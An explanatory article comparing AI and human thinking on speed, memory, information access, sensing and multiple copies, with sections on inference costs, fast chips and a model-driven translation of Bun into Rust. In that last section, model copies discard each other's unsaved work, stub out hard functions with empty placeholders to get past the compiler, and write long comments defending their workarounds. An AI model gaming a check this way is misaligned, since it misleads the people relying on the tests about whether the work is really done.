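# How AI could exceed human thinking: speed, memory, access to information, sensing and groups of minds

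## The five dimensions, and where humans stand on each

Artificial intelligence (AI) could exceed human thinking in several separate ways. A program runs faster on faster hardware. With more hardware, it can also work with more text at once, store more facts, search more documents, take readings from more sensors and run as many copies at the same time. A human brain can be expanded very little in these ways. Its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, the skull limits its size, and nobody knows how to copy it. Forecasts of superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, often start from a list of these differences.

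Most items on those lists fall under five dimensions: speed, memory, access to information, sensing, and many minds working together. All five concern quantity, not the quality of the thinking, so a machine could lead on every one by a wide margin and still make mistakes that a careful teenager would catch.

Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. During inference, the model can take into account only the text in its context window, which is measured in tokens and has to hold the question, any accompanying documents and whatever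 the model has written so far. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Because weights are numbers in a file, a company can run many copies of the same model at once, each with identical weights but its own context.

### Three lists of advantages

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted the possible advantages of a digital mind into four categories. Hardware advantages are greater serial speed (finishing sequential steps sooner), greater parallel power (doing more things at the same time) and more memory. Self-improvement advantages come from changing the mind itself, including better algorithms, new specialised modules and a motivational system without boredom. Co-operative advantages are copying, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of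 skills between minds. Human handicaps are biases that a digital mind might lack. Sotala pointed out that even small leads add up, since a mind that runs 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month each year.

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of signals between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group that includes reliability, lifespan and extra sensors. Five concern software: editability, duplicability, shared goals among copies, shared memories, and new modules or senses. Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, a speed superintelligence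 does what a human does but faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. The summary compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the newest list in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They chose its six advantages because all of them grow with computing power while the brain stays as it is. Unlike most of the older lists, theirs therefore implies that AI's advantages will grow over time. They estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, spending on them rises about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. The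 product is 11.25, which they round down. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors multiply too.

Several items fit more than one row of the table, and the placing is a matter of judgement.

| Dimension | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Greater serial power | Faster computing elements; faster internal signals | Internal processing speed; output speed |
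| Memory | More memory; parallel power used as a larger working memory | Storage capacity | Working memory capacity and memorization |
| Access to information | Faster reading and listening, under "superior communication" | Faster access to what is in storage | Input speed; memorization of large parts of the internet |
| Sensing | New senses, as one kind of mental module | Millions of extra sensors; new modalities | Input speed, given suitable sensors |
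| Groups of minds | Copying; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills | Duplicability; goal coordination; memory sharing | Lossless replication; high-bandwidth sharing of experience |
| Outside the five | Better algorithms; other new modules; adjustable motivation; absence of human biases | Number of elements; reliability and lifespan; editability; new modules and algorithms | Substrate independence (moving from one computer to another) |

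None of the three lists has a separate entry for access to information. Sotala and Bostrom were thinking mainly of minds that pass memories and skills to each other, and neither listed a program that had absorbed a large part of the web before anyone gave it a task.

The bottom row lists the two large omissions. Editability is the ability to try out changes in a mind, keep the good ones and discard the rest. It depends on how well people understand that mind. Genewein and colleagues observe that people have the complete code for an AI, unlike for a brain. With it, an engineer can copy or pause a model, but can't tell from the code alone which of several billion weights to change. Sotala recognized early that if nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from its parts, improvement has to proceed by trial and error.

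The five dimensions also leave out quality of thought, which is not fully separate from quantity. Bostrom suggested that a mind with a larger working memory might grasp at once relationships that humans can only work through laboriously. Sotala noted that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species, so more parallel hardware of the same kind could make a mind better as well as bigger. Neither suggestion establishes how much quality improves with quantity, which would have to be measured for each machine.

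### Human baselines

Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). People speak and type more slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses 160 words a minute for a narrator whom an audience can follow comfortably, and 120 for an advanced typist. At three quarters of a word per token, these rates are about 5.3 tokens a second for reading, 3.6 for speaking and 2.7 for typing.

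Zheng and Meister took their measure from information theory so that it would also cover activities without words. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To find the rate of a behaviour, they estimate how many different actions the person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task, and take the logarithm to base 2. The typist produces two words a second, or ten characters at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives ten bits a second. Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to type random letters, which suggests that they rely on this predictability. Meister explained the estimate more plainly in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that in the next second the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings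 of letters, and 1,000 is about 2 to the power of 10.

People also take in information slowly when they hardly have to move, so finger speed alone doesn't explain the limit. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first have to memorise it, and a recent record holder took in one of about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 17.7 bits a second. The record for memorising binary digits over five minutes works out at 4.9 bits a second.

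The figure of ten bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table also lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, recognising objects at 30 to 50, and speech at 39, compared with 13 for listening to English. For speech at least, part of the gap depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. A more serious objection, reported by Xie and Alanwar, comes from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They hold that the limit applies to deliberate cognition and leaves out unconscious control of the body, which they say carries most of a person's information. The objection seems right in that the method excludes such control by design. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026)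 describes the quantity as task-relevant information, meaning the distinctions a person can form, select and turn into an outcome. Ten bits a second, give or take a factor of a few, is therefore a fair baseline for reading, writing and choosing, but would be a poor one for catching a ball.

Humans think about one thing at a time, which may matter more than how fast they think. Their senses, by contrast, process thousands of signals in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although following several lines at once would be an enormous advantage in a timed game. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 parallel thoughts at ten bits a second each, the discrepancy between brain and behaviour would be much smaller, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

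Human working memory holds about four chunks by the standard estimate, which psychologists associate with Nelson Cowan. Bostrom gives "four or five", and Xie and Alanwar still cite the older figure of about seven. A chunk is whatever the person already knows as a unit, so it can be a single letter or an entire chess opening. Chess masters recall whole positions because they see familiar groups of pieces where a novice sees separate pieces. Working memory is therefore hard to compare directly with a context window, which is made up of tokens with a fixed form. Bostrom also warned against comparing it with a computer's RAM. Long-term storage is even harder to compare, with estimates ranging from about a billion bits to an upper bound of 50 terabytes.

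On access to information, Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person has heard and read between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than in the training text of a large language model. Reading more would not close the gap, because even someone who read at 238 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through only about 42 million words a year.

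Human senses are limited in both range and rate. By the usual textbook figures, the eye responds to wavelengths from roughly 380 to 700 nanometres and a young ear to pitches from about 20 to 20,000 hertz. Published rates seem to conflict because they were measured at different points along the nerve pathway. Zheng and Meister start at the photoreceptors, where the 6 million cones in one eye, at about 270 bits a second each, produce 1.6 billion bits a second. The retina then compresses the signal. The million nerve fibres leaving the eye can together carry at most about 100 million bits a second, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate from recordings of roughly 10 million. They also reproduce a table from the 1980s that lists touch at a million bits a second, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. No modern estimate exists for the whole touch channel.

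People take in a billion bits of sensory input a second but behave at a rate of ten bits a second, so they act on about one part in a hundred million of what they sense. A machine can therefore exceed human sensing in two ways. It can carry instruments that detect signals no human organ picks up, or it can use detail that reaches the eye but that no viewer acts on.

Groups are the one dimension on which humans have already scaled themselves up. Sotala remarked that adding people gives organisations more parallel power but no more serial speed, and that organisations lose efficiency as they grow, partly because members of a large group can leave the effort to others. No two brains share a memory, so members must pass on everything they learn through speech or text, at the rates above. *Superintelligence 5* adds that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. Still,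 a large group of experts is a far higher standard than one person, and authors differ on which standard a superintelligence must beat. Genewein and colleagues write that, at a minimum, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

### Why clock rates do not measure thought

Bostrom observed that neurons peak at about 200 hertz, seven orders of magnitude below a 2-gigahertz processor. This doesn't mean that a digital mind would think ten million times faster, as Bostrom's own remarks show. The brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, and they work at the same time. Anything a person does in under a second, such as recognising an object, which takes half a second, can use at most about a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. Each step must therefore involve a great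 deal of computation.

A processor, by contrast, may do one multiplication per tick. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it writes. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 200 billion operations per token, which would take 100 seconds on a 2 gigahertz processor doing one operation per tick. The typist, with neurons at 200 hertz, would be more than 250 times faster. Real systems avoid this delay only because they too divide the work among very many arithmetic units running at once.

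Counting total operations instead of ticks reverses the comparison. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, estimated that a desktop computer performs about 10 billion operations a second and that simulating a brain would take more than a billion billion, which puts the brain ahead by a factor of 100 million. But simulating a brain and doing what a brain does may not take the same number of operations. The estimates Sotala collected for running a mind range from 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, so any ratio based on such a figure deserves little trust.

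The clock comparison does hold for serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A fast processor is clearly faster than a brain at such work, and extra neurons don't help. For thinking in general, the only fair way to compare speed is to give the person and the machine the same task and time them both.

### Amdahl's law

Even an accurate speed of thought does not give the speed of a project. The rule that connects them comes from computer engineering, where Gene Amdahl used it in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a job can go *n* times faster and the rest cannot change. Then the whole job goes faster by a factor of

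1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If a 100-day project consists of 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for a laboratory to return samples, making the thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 19 days, a little over five times faster. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the total to 10.9 days, about nine times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so faster thinking alone can never speed it up more than tenfold. If half of the original time were waiting, the limit would be twofold.

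Sotala also cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl's law, which is that people seldom use more computing power to solve the same problem sooner. They take on a larger problem, in which the part that can be divided has grown and the fixed part has stayed about the same. A research group whose thinking became a hundred times faster might still wait ten days for its samples, but it could examine far more hypotheses before choosing which samples to order. The law limits the time saved on a fixed task but puts no such limit on how much gets done in that time, and a forecast that confuses the two can go wrong.

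### Kelly's objection

Some critics, such as the technology writer Kevin Kelly, reject the idea of machines that are "smarter than humans". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium that predates today's language models, Kelly argued that intelligence is a collection of many kinds of cognition, not a ladder with insects at the bottom and geniuses near the top. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but this does not rank them above humans.

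Comparing humans and machines on separate dimensions is compatible with all of that. Saying that one system reads faster than a person and another holds more in working memory requires scales for reading speed and memory, but not for intelligence as such. Kelly himself writes that artificial minds already exceed humans in certain dimensions, and gives calculators and Google's memory as examples. Comparisons can also be meaningful without a single scale. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated 1 April, claimed to prove that machines can never exceed humans in size. Size also has several dimensions, but an airliner is clearly bigger than its pilot.

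Kelly made two further claims that are harder to answer with a list. One is that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no single entity will do everything better than a human, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task after two centuries of industry. But trade-offs are most limiting when resources are fixed, and the resources available to AI are growing. One language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions with the same weights, which already makes it more general than the comparison with industrial machines would suggest, though its abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues call such profiles "jagged" and expect the first human-level systems to be superhuman at many tasks already. They do use a single scale, a theoretical score that averages performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight, but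 they use it to organise the discussion, and nobody can run it as a test.

He also argues against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He writes that no amount of thought will reveal how a cell ages without experiments, and experiments take time. This argument is the stronger half of the essay, and it restates Amdahl's law. How much it limits AI depends on how much of the work is waiting, which is a large share in biology and close to none in much of mathematics.

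### What a narrow channel may be good for

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that human slowness, which the baselines so far treat as a plain disadvantage, may have made people intelligent in the way they are. He defined the embodiment factor of an intelligence as its computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate. In his rough figures, a desktop computer performs 10 billion operations a second and communicates at a billion bits a second, a ratio of 10. A human performs perhaps a billion billion operations a second and communicates at about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10<sup>16</sup>. He compared the mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres, because nearly all the power has to go into control.

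Lawrence argues that people can pass on only a tiny part of what they think, so they cannot consult a common model of the world, and each has to build a private one that includes models of other people. Once two people have such models, they need to say very little. In his example, a man comes home, finds his partner silent on the sofa and goes to make her favourite hot drink. From the sound of the kettle, she understands that he knows her mother has died. Genewein and colleagues take up a point about machines from his later work, that a system with a wide communication channel may never need coarse abstractions, and so may never learn to form them, or may form very different ones. They respond that training on human text seems to give models the abstractions that humans have already made, but they leave open whether that is enough.

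Lawrence presents the idea as speculation, and no experiment has compared two otherwise equal minds with wide and narrow channels. Xie and Alanwar distinguish two causes that the idea treats as one. Minds need a shared code of discrete symbols because they are separate, however fast they think. The human code is so heavily compressed because human thought is slow. Copies of a model that talk to each other would still need a shared code, but they might not have to compress it as much.

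Compression may have helped human abstraction grow, but it also discards material that a reader with a wider channel can use. A research paper turns a branching search into a straight story and leaves out the failed attempts, which suits a reader limited to a few tens of bits a second. Xie and Alanwar cite work that replaced the story with a package containing the full record of the search and the raw evidence. On two benchmarks built from machine-learning research, accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, and on one of them the rate of successful reproduction rose from 57.4% to 64.4%.

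## Speed of thought: models that write a thousand tokens a second

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a language model that writes computer code at more than 1,000 tokens a second, a few hundred times as fast as people speak. It runs on chips the size of a dinner plate, made by Cerebras. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's main coding model at the time, and as its first model for programmers who watch the work and interrupt. By default it makes small edits and runs tests only when the user asks.

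A news report, *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, said Codex-Spark was roughly 15 times as fast as its predecessor. At the time, Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more capable model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote 68.2 tokens a second, or about 170 in a fast mode that cost more.

Codex-Spark is also worse at programming than the full model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It scored 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests software engineering tasks, while the full model scored 77.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*, so Codex-Spark failed nearly twice as often.

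Six months later OpenAI put a full-sized model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras chips. It was OpenAI's leading model that August, and the company's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its speed as up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times that of the standard service. OpenAI acknowledged that real-time speed had until then typically meant choosing a smaller or more specialised model. By 1 October the newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also had an Ultrafast mode. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) says it runs at up to eight times Astra's standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports the same factor for a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. These are the sellers' own figures, and "up to" means they describe the best case.

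### What limits the speed

A language model writes one token at a time because each token becomes part of the input for the next. For every token, the chip moves the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units, layer by layer, and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text so far. When the chip serves a single user, moving the weights takes far longer than multiplying them.

Many large models contain blocks of weights known as experts, and only a few experts help produce any one token, so the chips need to read only the active weights. Suppose the active weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chips together read 64 terabytes a second. Reading the weights once then takes about 1.6 milliseconds, so the model can write at most about 640 tokens a second, before any other delay. An H100, an older Nvidia chip, reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so reaching 64 would take about twenty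 of them. A single H100 couldn't hold the weights in its 80 gigabytes of memory, and even if it could, reading them would take 30 milliseconds per token, for a limit of 33 tokens a second.

Splitting the weights among more chips leaves each chip with less to read, but the chips then have to exchange results. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculated how long these exchanges take. Each layer in a standard model contains four matrix multiplications that must run in sequence, and after each one the chips add up their partial results before any can continue. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, therefore needs 320 exchanges per token.

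In Erdil's simplified model, passing a message to a neighbouring chip takes one microsecond. When *N* chips share the work, about √*N* of them take part in each exchange, and the data go round that group twice. The time per token is then

320 × 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1) + *R*/*N*

where *R* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B fills 140 gigabytes, so *R* is 42.4 milliseconds on an H100. The formula gives these speeds:

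| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignoring its memory size) | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 104 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 159 |

The language model runs fastest on 26 chips, where exchanges between chips already take longer than reading the weights. Quadrupling that number makes it slower. Erdil's fuller analysis adds a fixed delay for starting each exchange and a limit on how much data the links can carry. It puts the top speed at about 150 tokens a second, even with the weights stored at half the precision.

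Larger models take longer per token, and as a rule of thumb the time grows with the square root of the number of weights. The measurements that Erdil cites for Google's PaLM models fit this well. The best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, so the largest model took eight times as long as the smallest, though it was almost 70 times the size.

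A long text in the context window slows a model further, because the model stores numbers for every token it has processed and rereads them all to generate each new token. Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, reads 244 gigabytes of weights for each new token, and a context of 100,000 tokens adds another 36 gigabytes.

### The price of a fast token

Providers could run most models faster than they do, but it would cost more. Once a chip has fetched a layer's weights, it can apply them to many users' texts in the same pass. Erdil's formula implies that an H100 can serve about 300 requests together before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Up to that point, each added request lowers the cost per token for everyone. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut costs by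 a factor of 2.6.

The amount of data that chips exchange grows with the number of requests, so a provider who wants fast tokens has to limit this sharing and serve fewer users at once. Mixture-of-experts models also lose an advantage when they serve many users. With one user, the chips read only the few experts that the user's token needs, but with a hundred users, the tokens together need nearly every expert, so the chips have to read almost the whole model.

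In Erdil's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, doubling the speed can raise the cost per token about 170-fold. On H100s rented at $2 an hour each, a sensible compromise is 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens, with eight chips serving 58 requests together. The top speed is 122 tokens a second, but this takes 48 chips to serve one request. Those chips cost $96 an hour and write about 440,000 tokens an hour, or roughly $220 per million. A provider can stop well short of that speed. Some customers evidently pay for speed, since Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 fitted his model best if customers valued a token in proportion to the cube of its speed.

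So a standard speed is partly a choice about price. Astra's eightfold mode also suggests this, because it runs on GPUs rather than special chips. It also means that "14 times faster than standard" overstates the gap between Cerebras's hardware and the fastest speed GPUs can reach. OpenAI wrote in February that GPUs still gave the most cost-effective tokens for broad use, and it warned Codex-Spark users to expect queues at busy times.

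### Memory beside the processor

Chip makers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it up, but Cerebras leaves the wafer whole. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), written for the company, reports that each wafer carries 44 gigabytes of SRAM, a fast kind of memory that sits next to the arithmetic units. A GPU keeps most of its data in slower memory outside the processor. Most chips have little SRAM because it takes up much more space per gigabyte and costs more, as the newsletter article *Cerebras* explains. The 100 gigabytes in the example above would need three wafers. The weights stay where they are, and each token's data pass from wafer to wafer as they go through the layers.

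Cerebras attributes the slowness of GPUs to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Erdil's model suggests that bandwidth is only part of the reason. In it, doubling the bandwidth alone shortens the time per token by only about 20%, because the best achievable time varies roughly with the cube root of the reading time. Groq, another chip maker, also uses SRAM, and its chips read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100. By the cube-root rule, that would make them about 2.9 times as fast, and in 2024 Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips. A whole wafer probably also saves a good deal of communication time, since results only have to cross a piece of silicon instead of travelling between separate GPUs.

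A chip uses its arithmetic units much more efficiently when reading a prompt than when writing an answer, because it has every token of the prompt from the start and can process them in parallel. Erdil estimates that an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token, close to the ratio in OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o. Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* describes a system that divides the work accordingly, with Nvidia's GPUs reading the prompt and Cerebras's wafers writing the reply.

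### Drafting ahead

Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per pass of a large model, because a model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model processes the whole draft in a single pass, calculating the probability that it would have written each token. If the large model gives a token probability *p* and the small one gave it *q*, the system keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token, favouring tokens to which the small model gave too low a probability. The output has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written every token, so the method doesn't reduce quality.

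The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the small model's tokens. If it accepts each one with probability *a*, a draft of *k* tokens yields on average (1 − *a*<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *a*) usable tokens. Erdil found values of *a* between 0.7 and 0.9 for Llama models. At 0.8, a draft of five yields 3.4 usable tokens. If the small model takes a tenth of the large one's time per token, the pair writes about 2.2 times as fast as the large model alone. Lengthening the draft to 20 tokens reduces the speed-up to about 1.6, because the draft takes four times as long to write and yields only 4.9 usable tokens. In Erdil's full calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, drafting raises the speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a similar cost per token.

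Diffusion language models can write several tokens in one step without a separate drafter. According to *Sequential Diffusion Language Models* (2025), earlier models of this type often lost quality when they wrote more than one token per step. The paper's design commits to extra tokens only when the model is confident enough about them. It reached speed-ups of up to 3.5 times, and users can lower the confidence threshold for speed or raise it for accuracy.

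### Compared with a person

The comparison below sets these machine speeds against human speech, at 3.6 tokens a second, and human reading, at 5.3. It assumes that the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol is a fourteenth of 750 tokens a second, or about 54.

| Model and mode | Tokens a second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 280 | 190 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 210 | 140 |
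| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 48 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 19 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 15 | 10 |

At 1,000 tokens a second, a model could write a 90,000-word novel in two minutes, and a person would need more than six hours to read it. The conversion from tokens to words assumes English prose. Code breaks into tokens differently, so the multiples for Codex-Spark are less precise than they look.

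These ratios are a sound measure of writing speed but a much weaker measure of thinking speed. People recognise a face, or see that a chess move loses, without putting anything into words, and a mathematician may look at a page for an hour and then write one line. Much of a model's work is also unwritten, because all its layers run for every token and only the token appears. The ratios are most meaningful for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, where Zheng and Meister's figure of about ten bits a second suggests that human thought is not much faster than speech.

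Models may also need many more tokens than a person to solve the same problem. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that, on a given benchmark, a model that reasons before it answers can write orders of magnitude more tokens than one that answers directly. A person who solves a problem by talking it through in 100 words takes 37 seconds. If a model needs 10,000 tokens for the same problem, it would finish in 10 seconds at Codex-Spark's speed, nearly four times as fast as the person. GPT-5.6 Sol at its standard speed would take about three minutes, longer than the person.

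Timing whole tasks avoids this problem. Cerebras has done so, but only to compare machines with each other. In one of the tests Er reports, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Sol was seven times as fast overall, although it wrote tokens 11 times as fast. It may have written more tokens per question, or some of its time may have gone to delays that faster writing does not shorten.

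A cleaner test ran the same model in both modes on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. Ultrafast finished 5.6 times sooner, and Cerebras reported no loss of quality. If the model really wrote 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went on other things, such as running tools. Even instant writing would then have made the tasks only about nine times faster. OpenAI ran into the same limit with Codex-Spark. At 1,000 tokens a second, a 200-token edit takes a fifth of a second to write, and the round trip to a distant server can add another tenth. OpenAI rewrote parts of its software and cut the overhead of each round trip by 80%.

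The complaint that fast models are small was fair in February, but it is much weaker now that full-sized models have fast modes. However, a fast mode only increases how much a model can write in a given time, and the model still makes the same mistakes.

### Reasoning longer in the same time

A faster model can give better answers if it uses the saved time to reason more. Suppose a caller to a help line will tolerate ten seconds of silence. At 54 tokens a second, a model can write 540 tokens of reasoning before it answers, about a page of notes. At 750 tokens a second, it can write 7,500, which leaves room to try an approach, find the error and start again. Several agents working in parallel could write as many tokens in total, but only a faster model can fit a longer single chain of steps into those ten seconds.

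How much the extra reasoning helps depends on the task. *The Reasoning Tax* compared the accuracy that reasoning added with the tokens it used, in 151 runs across seven benchmarks. Reasoning added the most accuracy per token on tasks of sequential inference, where each step builds on the one before. It added less on tasks that mainly test recall, and on tasks where models already scored close to the maximum and had little room to improve. The recall result makes sense, since a model can't work out a date it never learned.

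Using a better model is an alternative to reasoning for longer. OpenAI lets users choose how much effort GPT-6.1 Sol puts into an answer, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the results at each setting. The firm's *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that no other model matches the scores of the low and medium settings with fewer tokens. At the higher settings, a different model could reach the same score with fewer tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol on the firm's index of general ability while using only 10 to 30% more tokens, and much of that gain presumably came from the model itself rather than the extra length.

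Genewein and colleagues think steady gains in capability may require exponentially growing computing power, though they also consider faster gains possible. If longer reasoning brought only steady gains, each doubling of its length would add the same number of points to a score. A fourteenfold increase in speed would then allow just under four doublings in the same time. To gain as many points again without taking longer, GPT-5.6 Sol would have to write more than 10,000 tokens a second.

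## Speed of work: half a million lines of code translated in eleven days

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used up to 64 copies of a language model at a time to translate Bun, a large piece of software, from one programming language to another in eleven days. He estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year, so the work went roughly 33 times faster. That figure covers the whole task, from planning to a program that passes its tests.

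Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Sumner wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to decide when to free each piece of memory. Mistakes in doing this had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects code with many of these mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), and translating them by hand would have meant a year without bug fixes or new features. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he was reporting on his employer's product.

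### Dividing and checking the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. It also listed how long the program needs each piece of data. The copies of the model that translated the code worked from these two documents. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448.

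One copy translated a file, two others looked for bugs in the result, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but none of the translator's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that code the compiler had accepted would make Bun free a piece of memory while another component was still using it, and then free it a second time. Sumner ran about 50 of these loops, which he calls workflows, up to four at a time with 16 copies in each.

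His log records about 758,000 new lines by 4 p.m. on the first day of coding, nine hours after the first entry. None of the code worked yet. The compiler later listed about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided them among 64 copies of the AI. Further workflows got Bun's individual commands to run and then started on its tests.

Those tests existed before the project began. They are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and check Bun's behaviour from outside, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux they make 1.39 million checks. A copy could therefore find out whether a change worked without asking Sumner. When the tests first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 did. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, after every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that the project did not skip or delete any tests.

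Sumner spent most of the eleven days watching the workflows. When something went wrong, he had the model change the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He compared a lot of the new code with the original himself, but for most of the million new lines he relied on the reviewing copies and the tests.

### Failures, and the result so far

Two minutes into the first full run, the copies began to undo each other's work. They shared a folder, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded everyone's unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the copies among four folders, since a folder for each would have filled the disk. Later, copies told to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph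 to justify it.

The tests missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a safety check also contained an instruction that the program needed. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the instruction disappeared with the check. In another, the model had left in a temporary number, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

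By July, according to Sumner, the new version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2 to 5% faster. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Some of these gains came from work done after the translation. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on 8 July that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had been running on the Rust version for nearly a month. Sumner also quotes an engineer at Prisma, a software company, who said the Rust version handled memory leaks and connection failures that had troubled the old one. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reported that the general public could then get the new version only as a test release. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Sumner, though Claude Code's users would probably have noticed if Bun were badly broken.

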